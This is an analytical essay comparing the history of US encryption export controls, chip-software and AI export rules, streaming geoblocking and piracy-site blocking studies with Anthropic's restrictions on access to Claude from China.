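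### Licences and the 40-bit limit

American law treated encryption that kept data secret as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the government began to loosen this system in 1983. In 1992 it agreed with a software trade association on an exception for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. These programs moved to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and makers could sell them widely after one review.

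To qualify, a program had to use one of two approved methods, and customers had to be unable to alter the encryption. The State Department sent the maker a random key and some test data, then checked that the maker had encrypted the data correctly. The conditions also set a 512-bit limit on the numbers a program could use to agree on a key with another computer, a limit that caused trouble more than 20 years later.

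Some customers could get stronger products. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for moving money. Foreign firms under American control usually got a licence too, so exports depended on a test of ownership, as access to Claude does now. Sellers often couldn't tell in advance whether a customer would pass. The council's committee heard about a break-in at a multinational's support offices in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules were an obstacle because a Chinese company owned the site.

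### A free program and a broken key

Licences gave the government power over companies that sold software, but much less over people who gave it away. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon posted it online and copied it abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, although convicting him would not have removed those copies. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

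The rules also failed to stop code from being exported in print. In 1994 Philip Karn, an American network engineer, asked officials whether he could export a cryptography textbook that contained complete programs. They ruled that anyone could export the book, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. PGP's supporters later published its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into a working program.

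Meanwhile, the encryption that companies could export freely was proving weak. A key of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, so an attacker with enough computing power can try them all. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA did this to a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. The message, posed as a challenge, was an order form with a made-up name and address sent to Netscape, which made the leading web browser. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, Doligez found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities.

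In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken

$$\frac{2^{40}}{830{,}000} \approx 1.3 \text{ million seconds} \approx 15 \text{ days}.$$

Each extra bit doubles the time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on the student's machine |
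|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

Even 56-bit keys could soon be broken. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a purpose-built machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The council's committee found no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

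### What the controls delayed

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread and make more of the world's communications unreadable to them in the long run, and they used export controls to delay this. Licensing also let them see in detail how American products worked and influence what companies put in them. They would have learned much less about a foreign competitor's products. Anthropic similarly wants its access rules to provide delay and some knowledge of who is doing what.

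There is fairly good evidence that the controls delayed encryption in ordinary software. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited how much encryption they sold abroad. Foreign firms had not filled the gap by January 1996, when the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from any non-American maker. A company in Paris that wanted a spreadsheet or a browser usually bought an American one and got whatever encryption came with it.

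Critics replied that separate encryption programs were easy to find. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But many people who would use encryption built into their email would never install another program for it, and some of the separate programs were poor. One Danish product used keys of eight typed characters. If a user chose only lower-case letters, the number of possible keys was

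$$26^8 \approx 209 \text{ billion},$$

less than a fifth of the number for a 40-bit key. The committee did not think that American programs of the same kind were any better on average. It judged the foreign ones from brochures and manuals, because Trusted Information Systems had copies of fewer than 10 per cent of the products on its list.

The committee also pointed out a serious problem with the evidence for delay, because Americans could legally buy any encryption they liked and hardly used it either. People abroad might have gone without it because of the controls or because they didn't care, and the committee suspected both. Estimates of how many people give up on Claude when Anthropic blocks them have the same problem, since some of those people might have lost interest anyway.

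The controls did little against the most capable targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and the committee accepted that some foreign targets were already using practically unbreakable systems. But the NSA listens to millions of conversations and could benefit from every careless official or company that left its messages unencrypted, so a control that affected only people who stuck with the default could still be useful. An AI provider worried about one skilled attacker gains much less from deterring careless people.

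### Weaker products at home

The export rules weakened encryption inside the United States, even though they placed no limit on what could be sold there. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but the version it offered for download had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans downloaded the 40-bit version. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew to do so.

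Making separate domestic and export versions of a product was expensive, mainly because the company had to sell and support both. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration relied on companies' reluctance to do this to influence what Americans could buy. From late 1996, the administration let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which gives someone other than the user a way to obtain the key. Businesses understood the value of recovering a lost key, but many objected to government involvement.

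Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos avoids holding everyone to the weaker product, but it means vetting each organisation that wants the stronger one.

### Foreign products and the relaxation of 2000

The council's committee recommended in 1996 that the government relax the controls gradually without abolishing them, Tech Monitor reported. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily and the government should raise the limit as technology improved. It also warned that foreign competitors would step in if American firms could not meet demand.

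Three years later, researchers at George Washington University looked for those competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used strong encryption, mostly with keys of 112 bits or more. The researchers also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and thought that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average.

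Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work. The survey counted products but not their users, and only about a fifth of the products used the strong methods. It is therefore strong evidence that a determined buyer could get good encryption abroad, but weak evidence of how many people did.

The German company Brokat is better evidence of harm to American business. An official advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier. It broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it held half of the European market. Encryption brought in 10 per cent or less of its revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign firm win customers for much more than encryption.

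The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996 the president moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. The government was still processing 1,749 licence applications in the 1999 fiscal year. In January 2000, new rules let companies export mass-market encryption of any key length after a single review, except to a few countries under embargo. People could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition was only one of the pressures behind these changes. American companies also lobbied hard, and a federal judge had ruled, in a case about a student's encryption program, that source code was speech.

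Foreign suppliers remained after American firms could compete freely. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. But very few of the 1999 products were still on the list, so most of the foreign products that had undermined the controls did not last.

### The flaws of 2015

Web software of the 1990s often included both strong encryption and a weaker export-grade version, and the two computers in a connection chose which to use. The weak option had no purpose after 2000, but many programs kept it. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let someone who could intercept a connection trick both sides into using an export-grade 512-bit key. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. The researchers demonstrated the attack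 on the NSA's website.

Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the team could break a single connection in about a minute. This exposed about 7 per cent of the secure websites among the million most popular.

The limit still put people at risk 15 years after the government dropped it, most of whom had no connection to its intended foreign targets. A provider that weakens a hosted model for some customers can undo the change everywhere by updating its own servers, but weakened software on millions of other people's computers is much harder to fix.

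### When a control is pointless

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress stated that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items". The act's statement of policy describes multilateral controls as the most effective. It still allows unilateral controls but asks the government to limit them to protecting specific American interests.

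An older procedure gives exporters a way to challenge a particular control. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, evidence that foreigners already sell something equivalent. The item has to meet four conditions:

- People in the country concerned can actually get it.
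- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable, including in whatever respect led the government to control it.

The Commerce Secretary decides within four months. If all four conditions hold, the government normally drops the unilateral control or approves the licence, but the president can keep the control for national security. The president must then try to persuade the other governments to close off the foreign supply.

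US export controls on encryption never had to pass a mandatory review of foreign availability. While encryption was on the munitions list, officials could ignore foreign suppliers. The law required them to consider foreign supply for goods on the Commerce Department's list, but when the president moved encryption there in 1996, he exempted it from any such review. The government evidently expected some reviews to go against the controls.

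Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would easily meet three of the conditions as a substitute for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can download it, it comes from China, and the number of copies is unlimited, although running them takes expensive hardware. The dispute would be about quality, which Anthropic and Epoch AI judged differently. The condition about the reason for the control would matter most, because a model could be a good substitute for writing software but not for breaking into networks.

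### Chip-design software in 2025

Chip designers depend on software to lay out and check billions of components. Three firms supply roughly three-quarters of it worldwide. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the third is a US-based division of the German company Siemens. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told all three that they needed licences to sell to China. They halted sales and cut off technical support. On 2 July the department lifted the requirement as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need.

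This control had an immediate effect, unlike a ban on a program with hundreds of foreign equivalents. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. In September it blamed weak results partly on Chinese customers starting fewer new designs because of the restrictions, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Investors bid up Chinese suppliers' shares as soon as news of the halt broke, expecting those companies to gain.

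The halt was too short to test whether China could replace the software. Designing a chip can take more than a year, and engineers who had already installed the tools could generally keep using them until their licence keys expired. The most advanced designs would have suffered first, because they rely most on updates and support from the software's maker. A halt of several years would have been a much harder test and would have given Chinese suppliers a captive market.

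A concentrated market doesn't prevent leaks either. In July 2025, the same month the halt ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to export violations and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had spent years supplying a military university on the American blacklist, which bought under another name. Anthropic found the same weakness in its rules when Ant's employees used Claude through a Singapore entity.

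The outcome suggests another risk, that a control on something China can't easily replace will be traded away because it is valuable in a negotiation. Washington gave this one up within weeks in a deal over rare earths. The 40-bit limit would not have had that bargaining value.

### American rules for AI

The three AI rules that the US government has written since 2025 allow for open channels in different ways, and two have had little or no effect so far.

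#### Model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about twice what the largest models of the time had used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused licences for companies outside both the United States and its 18 close partners.

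The rule exempted open-weight models, presumably because a licence is useless for a file that anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, for example, a company would have needed a licence only for closed models above that level. The threshold would have risen as open models improved.

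This exemption resembles the foreign-availability test, except that it adjusts automatically and also counts American open-weight models. Any developer could therefore have weakened the control on everyone else's closed models by publishing a good enough open-weight model. The exemption realistically reflects what a control can achieve, but it gives a government no reason to ask whether developers should publish such models.

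The rule was never tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Providers that keep their weights secret now do so by choice, since no dedicated American control requires it.

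#### Companies owned by blacklisted firms

On 30 September 2025, less than a month after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, BIS published its own. It extended the restrictions on companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List to any firm they own at least 50 per cent of. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, the rule covers C, even though the listed company's indirect stake in C is only a quarter.

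BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but days before that deadline BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES linked the extension to the continuing trade truce (*US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026).

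In its 2025 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. This could be because few such sales take place, or because most exporters would have dropped these customers rather than apply. In the second case, the rule would have had a much larger effect than the estimate suggests.

Anthropic's rule is broader because it covers majority-owned subsidiaries of any company based in an unsupported country, whether or not the US government has blacklisted the parent company. It has also stayed in force throughout the government's suspension. One practical argument for a provider acting alone is that a private company can keep a restriction that a government has given up in negotiations, though customers and investors might press Anthropic to drop its rule.

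#### Renting chips abroad

BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule, which disrupted ByteDance's plans in Malaysia, would stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips in other countries.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Customers are classified by where their ultimate parent is based, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

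Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing capacity. Perkins Coie equated 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

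BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentioned import restrictions as a possible response. Anthropic can't impose import restrictions on a country such as Singapore when a reseller there ignores its terms.

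The licence requirement covers chips but not a model's answers. BIS held in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The US government has mostly kept that position, except in the June 2026 order, which treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. Chinese companies that can no longer rent enough chips to train a model may therefore be more inclined to buy answers from OpenAI or Google.

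### What carries over to AI models

As with PGP, nobody can recall copies of open-weight models, and the diffusion rule's exemption reflected this. The main difference is that the strongest open-weight models need expensive chips, whereas PGP worked on an ordinary home computer. A government can therefore limit how much a large user does with a downloaded model by controlling the chips, as the November 2026 rule tries to do, but this won't stop an attacker who needs only a few rented machines.

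A hosted model is closer to chip-design software than to encryption software, which had no equivalent way to cut off users. Its maker has even more control than a chip-design software company does. A chip designer can keep using an installed copy until the licence key expires, but a customer who loses a Claude account loses Claude the same day.

The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. A block on Claude is less promising, because Chinese programmers who pay resellers for it have chosen it deliberately. Blocks are more promising when a company builds a model into a product people already use, as Microsoft does with Copilot, because office workers who don't get the assistant probably won't look for a reseller.

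Encryption was also easier for rivals to match than frontier AI models are. The mathematics was public, and a small team could turn it into a product. Once a foreign company could offer sound 128-bit encryption, American controls could no longer delay its competitors, because customers did not need 256 bits the following year. Matching a frontier model takes far more money and computing power, and frontier models keep improving.

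A provider that restricts each new model can gain a few months with each release, while the encryption controls could delay each customer only once. But each delay lasts only while the provider, or a few providers with similar rules, stays ahead. If progress at the frontier slowed, open-weight models would catch up permanently, and restrictions on hosted models would become as pointless as the 40-bit limit was by 1999.

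## What streaming geoblocking and piracy blocking show

The effects of restricting online video are much better documented than those of the American export rules on encryption. Nobody recorded how many people abroad went without strong encryption because of those rules. With online video, companies have withheld films and programmes from particular countries or shops, courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites, and economists have tracked how viewers responded.

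### Rights sold by country

A film studio usually sells the rights to a film separately in each country. An Australian broadcaster will pay more if nobody else can show the film to Australians, so a streaming service that has bought only the American rights has to keep Australians out. It does this by geoblocking, which means looking up the viewer's internet address in a database that matches addresses to countries, then showing that country's catalogue or refusing to play anything. Viewers can use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere, and the service can respond by blocking addresses it knows belong to VPN companies.

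Many people got round these checks. Before Netflix opened in Australia in March 2015, many Australians already paid for its American service. A commonly quoted estimate, which didn't come from Netflix, was about 200,000 households. Netflix had little reason to look hard for these customers, because it collected their subscriptions while the Australian rights holders lost the business. Microsoft has been in a similar position with Chinese buyers of OpenAI's models.

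In January 2016, about a week after opening in 130 more countries, Netflix announced that it would stop subscribers from using VPNs to watch other countries' catalogues. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, later played down the number of people affected, as studios and investors would have wanted. Surveys for the European Commission in 2015 and 2019 found that only a minority of internet users had tried to use a service meant for viewers in another EU country. The rest may have been content with what they could get at home, so the surveys don't show that geoblocking stopped them.

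### When the legal version disappears

When Anthropic bars a country, it stops selling the legal version of its product there. Similarly, on 1 December 2007, the American television network NBC's programmes disappeared from Apple's iTunes store. NBC wanted to vary its prices, and Apple wanted to charge the same for nearly every episode. People could still buy old NBC series on DVD, or download them illegally through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from one another's computers.

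Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, compared illegal downloads in the two weeks before and after NBC's withdrawal from iTunes. They used a difference-in-differences method, taking programmes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, to estimate how piracy of NBC's programmes would have changed anyway. Piracy of the other networks' programmes rose by 5.8 per cent, and piracy of NBC's rose by 11.4 per cent on top of that. DVD sales at Amazon did not change.

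The 11.4 per cent rise came to about 48,000 extra illegal downloads a day, nearly twice the number of episodes that people had been buying on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues infer that learning to pirate takes a large one-off effort, so somebody who has learned how in order to replace one bought episode can then download many more for free. Some of the new pirates may also have downloaded ABC's programmes, in which case the comparison understates the effect. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by a smaller amount, which could have been chance. If an AI provider blocks a country for a few months, some of its customers might likewise switch to a reseller and not come back.

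Netflix's 2016 expansion produced a second test, in Indonesia. Telkom, the state-owned company that ran about 86 per cent of the country's fixed-line network, blocked Netflix three weeks after it arrived. Netflix had no permit, and Telkom shared the film censors' concerns about violent and adult content. In *The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search*, Lu, Rajavi and Dinner counted Google searches for pirated copies of 304 titles in Indonesia and in 40 other Asian countries where Netflix had opened on the same day and stayed available.

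The other countries' searches had not moved in step with Indonesia's before the block, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Lu and colleagues instead compared Indonesia with a weighted mix of those countries, chosen to match its earlier record. After the block, searches for pirated copies were 19.7 per cent higher in Indonesia than in this mix. The rise was smaller for Netflix's own productions than for those it licensed, probably because the block also reduced the publicity that makes people look for a new show.

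Not every search leads to a download, and part of the gap may have opened because piracy fell where Netflix stayed available. Still, the gap disappeared once other legal streaming services reached Indonesia that summer, so viewers didn't need Netflix in particular as long as they could buy something similar.

Hollywood studios also used to withhold films by delay, opening them in the United States weeks before other countries, but a pirated copy was typically online within a week of the American opening. *Reel Piracy* (Danaher and Waldfogel, 2016) covers 678 films in 17 countries between 2003 and 2006, the years in which BitTorrent spread. Films that opened late earned less even before piracy was easy, perhaps because distributors released films first in the countries where they expected them to do well. Danaher and Waldfogel therefore looked at how much this earnings gap grew, and whether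 it grew more for science fiction and action films, which pirates favoured.

| Period | Takings lost per week of delay, science fiction and action | Takings lost per week of delay, other films |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2005–06 | 3.2% | 1.9% |

They attributed only the last gap, 1.3 percentage points a week, to piracy. On that cautious estimate, piracy before the local opening cost films at least 7 per cent of their takings abroad, or about $240 million in 2005 in the countries studied. They found no clear loss in the United States, where people could buy a ticket from the first day. McKenzie and Walls (2013) similarly found that the delay between the American and Australian openings increased piracy early in a film's run, although the box-office loss was relatively small.

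If the 7 per cent estimate is about right, most foreign filmgoers waited for the cinema even though a free copy was available almost at once. That supports the view that modest friction deters many people. But they may also have waited because watching a download on a laptop was a poor substitute for going to the cinema, and because BitTorrent was still new. Rather than rely on audiences to wait, the studios cut the average delay before foreign release from 10.5 weeks in 2004 to four in 2010. Digital projection helped by making it cheaper to open everywhere at once.

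### One site, then 19, then 53

Blocking a piracy site closes an illegal channel and leaves the legal ones open, so it is a better guide to a crackdown on transfer stations than to a ban on customers. In 2012 British courts required the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The courts required blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The films stayed online, and people could still reach them through an unblocked site or a VPN.

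Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records from a company that pays volunteers to let software log the sites they visit. The panel for the 2014 blocks had 24,620 people. Nearly everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so there was no untouched group to compare with. Instead, the researchers compared people according to how much each had used the sites before they went dark. Somebody who had never visited them lost nothing, while somebody who had visited 20 times a month lost a great deal. In simplified form, they estimated

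$$\text{change in a person's visits} = \text{general trend} + \beta \times \text{earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites}.$$

For visits to paid streaming services in 2014, β was about 1 per cent. Someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month increased their visits to paid services by roughly 10 per cent more than someone who had never used the blocked sites. The method assumes that, without the block, heavy and light users would have changed their habits at the same pace. The researchers checked this assumption using data from the three months before each block.

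Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did little to increase paid viewing. People who had used the site visited other torrent sites and VPN sellers' sites more often, and any increase in their use of paid services had disappeared after a month.

The 19 website blocks of 2013 raised affected users' visits to paid services by about 8 per cent. Visits to unblocked cyberlockers, sites that store files for direct download, also fell. Visits to other torrent sites did not fall, and more people looked for VPNs.

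After 53 piracy sites were blocked in 2014, visits to them fell by 88 per cent, and visits to other piracy sites fell too. Affected users visited paid services 7 to 12 per cent more than they would have without the blocks.

Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations for why blocking many piracy sites works when blocking one doesn't. A large round of blocks might frighten pirates by showing that the authorities were serious, or it might make piracy more trouble because fewer people already knew another site they trusted. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of piracy site, but in 2013 visits to torrent sites were unaffected. Some of the 19 blocked sites had been catalogues of links to files on cyberlockers. Without these catalogues, the files were harder to find, and cyberlocker visits fell. This fits the second explanation, but torrent use among heavier pirates was already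 rising before the block, so the torrent evidence is less reliable.

The different results of blocking one site and blocking many may have another cause. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, a few months before the courts acted against The Pirate Bay. By late 2013 paid streaming was more familiar, so pirates who lost their usual site had a better-known legal service to turn to. The evidence for 2012 and 2013 is also thinner than for 2014, because privacy rules limited the researchers to averages for ten groups of users.

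In the raw averages for 2012, the heaviest group of users cut its visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 a month to 12 and increased its visits to other torrent sites from 80 to 103. Only about a tenth of the lost visits reappeared at those other sites. Some of the rest may have gone to copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses, and users may have downloaded more films per visit elsewhere. But the figures are consistent with a real fall in piracy, even after a single block.

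The gains were modest even when the blocks worked. An increase of 7 to 12 per cent meant one extra session on a paid service every four to six months for the average affected person. Among blocked pirates with no subscription, the 2014 round raised the chance of subscribing by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Danaher and colleagues chose not to estimate how much total piracy fell, because heavy users' visits to unblocked sites were already declining. People selected for unusually heavy use in one quarter tend to be lighter users in the next.

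### Later blocks

Most of the later evidence comes from the same small group of researchers. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, they applied the British method to two rounds of blocking in India and one in Brazil. Legal viewing rose each time, but in Brazil users also moved to piracy sites that remained open, even though the authorities had blocked 174 sites at once.

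Another Brazilian case suggests that closing one site can have some effect. In November 2015 police shut MegafilmesHD, which had about 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilians for three months on either side of the raid. People who had used the site increased their visits to similar piracy sites by 20 per cent, but also their visits to Netflix by 6 per cent. MegafilmesHD may have been harder to replace than The Pirate Bay because it was unusually convenient, with a Portuguese menu and films that were nearly all in Portuguese or had Portuguese dubbing or subtitles.

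| Place and date | Sites closed | Visits to paid or legal services | Visits to other piracy sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2012 | 1 | No lasting rise | Rose at torrent sites |
| Britain, 2013 | 19 | Up 8% | Fell at cyberlockers only |
| Britain, 2014 | 53 | Up 7–12% | Fell |
| Brazil, 2015 | 1 | Up 6% (Netflix) | Up 20% at similar sites |
| India, 2019 | 380 | Up 8.1% | No significant rise |
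| India, 2020 | 173 | Up 3.1% | No significant rise |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 | Up 5.2% | Rose |

The increase in legal viewing has little relation to the number of sites blocked. Blocking 380 sites in India increased legal viewing about as much as blocking 19 in Britain, and blocking one popular site in Brazil did more than blocking 173 in India. The countries and years differ too much for a strict comparison, but the number of easy alternatives that ordinary users already know about probably matters more than the number of sites blocked.

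Every study in the table covered only a few months, and users may drift back later. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that he would like to follow people for longer, but that tracking companies can't keep large panels together. All the studies came from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has received several million dollars from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' lobby group, which campaigns for site blocking. The gifts came without conditions, and the researchers say they work independently. They also published the failure of the 2012 block, a result unfavourable to the studios.

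Researchers outside that group found a smaller effect. Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, worked with a large telecoms company during a programme that blocked piracy sites in batches without going through a court. Households' internet traffic, which the researchers used as a sign of piracy, fell significantly, but they found no significant change in households' use of the legal services included in their packages, apart from slightly more television viewing.

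An earlier version, *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity* (2017), reported that some legal services did gain. It also found that people searched more for ways around the blocks, and that BitTorrent users were more likely to stay active in districts where such searches were common. The blocks worked less well in homes with teenagers.

Supporters of blocking often quote the fall in traffic to the blocked sites, which makes blocking look more effective because it leaves out visits to other pirate sites. An IP House report, summarised in Advanced Television's *Site-blocking reduces piracy*, puts the fall at 89 per cent in Britain, 70 per cent in Portugal and 69 per cent in Australia. Visits to the Pirate Bay fell by 80 to 95 per cent after it was blocked in 2012. A count of the reseller accounts that Anthropic has closed would mislead in the same way.

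### Speed and mistakes in Italy

Films keep their value for months, but a pirated football match is worth little once it ends, so Italy built a system to block illegal streams during the match. Under a 2023 law, rights holders report an internet address or site name through a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check the report first.

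In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues examined a leaked list of blocks and confirmed most of it against two public lookup pages. By June 2025 the list covered about 10,900 addresses and 42,700 site names. The researchers think streamers may have evaded the blocks by moving to new addresses, many of them rented. One hosting company accounted for more than 9 per cent of the blocked addresses, which suggests that streamers there were rotating through addresses.

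The blocks stayed in place after the streams ended. Nearly 99 per cent of the addresses on the list were still blocked in June 2025, so anyone who later rents one of them is blocked too. Many unrelated sites can share one address, and a single mistaken block in February 2024 cut Italians off from more than 40,000 websites. That October a rights holder reported part of Google's network, and Google Drive and YouTube stopped working in Italy for several hours.

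The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that rights holders are quick to ask for blocks "because they bear none of the costs". Its paper appears to be connected with Nord Security, which sells VPNs and so has an interest in the question, but the Italian record supports the argument. An AI provider that turns away customers does bear much of the cost, as Anthropic did when it gave up revenue from Chinese-owned firms, so it has a reason to block only the customers it means to. That reason would weaken if governments ordered banks and hosting companies to do the blocking.

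AI providers can also target restrictions more precisely than Italian internet companies can. Anthropic sees an account's requests and activity over time, while an internet company under Piracy Shield gets only an IP address or domain name to block. But pressure to act quickly would push an AI provider towards cruder tests, such as banning everyone who pays with a certain kind of card, and many of the people banned would be harmless.

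### From films to hosted models

Anthropic's rules for China resemble NBC's withdrawal of its programmes, and the television evidence suggests that some former or would-be customers will turn to unofficial sellers. Closing those sellers' accounts is more like the British blocks. The combination is harder to enforce than either case suggests, because British people who gave up piracy could subscribe to Netflix, but a programmer in Beijing has no legitimate way to buy Claude.

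When one service is restricted, others can take its place, as other streaming services did in Indonesia. This is acceptable to a provider that mainly wants to keep certain people from using its own model, but the restriction prevents harm only if the substitute is less useful for causing it.

The British results fit the invented example in which blocking one company's customers only sent them to a rival. In 2012 The Pirate Bay was one well-known site among several, and its users knew where else to go. A ban by one American provider is much the same while OpenAI still sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore and the open-weight models can still be downloaded. But the British study doesn't show that a provider must close every channel. Blocking 53 sites left many others open and still changed behaviour, because people who wanted an easy free film could no longer find one easily.

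People who buy Claude through a transfer station may be harder to discourage, because they have already accepted the risk of losing their money, which most film pirates never had to do. In that respect they resemble the heaviest pirates more than the occasional ones.

However, an AI provider keeps more control over its product than a film studio does. A pirated film is a perfect copy that the studio can't degrade or take back once it is online. A transfer station relies on accounts that Anthropic can close, and what it delivers is often worse than the genuine service. Earlier research reviewed by Danaher and colleagues suggests that control over the source matters. The studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent after the American authorities shut Megaupload, which stored pirated films itself. When the German site Kino.to closed, new sites soon replaced it, because it had only linked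 to films stored elsewhere.

Transfer stations are like Kino.to in that when one closes, another can open and connect to the same model. But Anthropic can act against the accounts behind every station at once. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model because, like a pirated film, it can be copied and shared without going through its maker.

Piracy blocking and AI access restrictions differ most in what counts as success. In the 2014 panel, 122 people had been visiting the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. After the blocks, they visited piracy sites of all kinds about 78 times a month, down from 264. That 70 per cent fall is a success for a studio, since every film not pirated is a possible sale, but it would reassure an AI provider trying to stop a serious cyberattack much less, because an attacker may need only one of the remaining visits.
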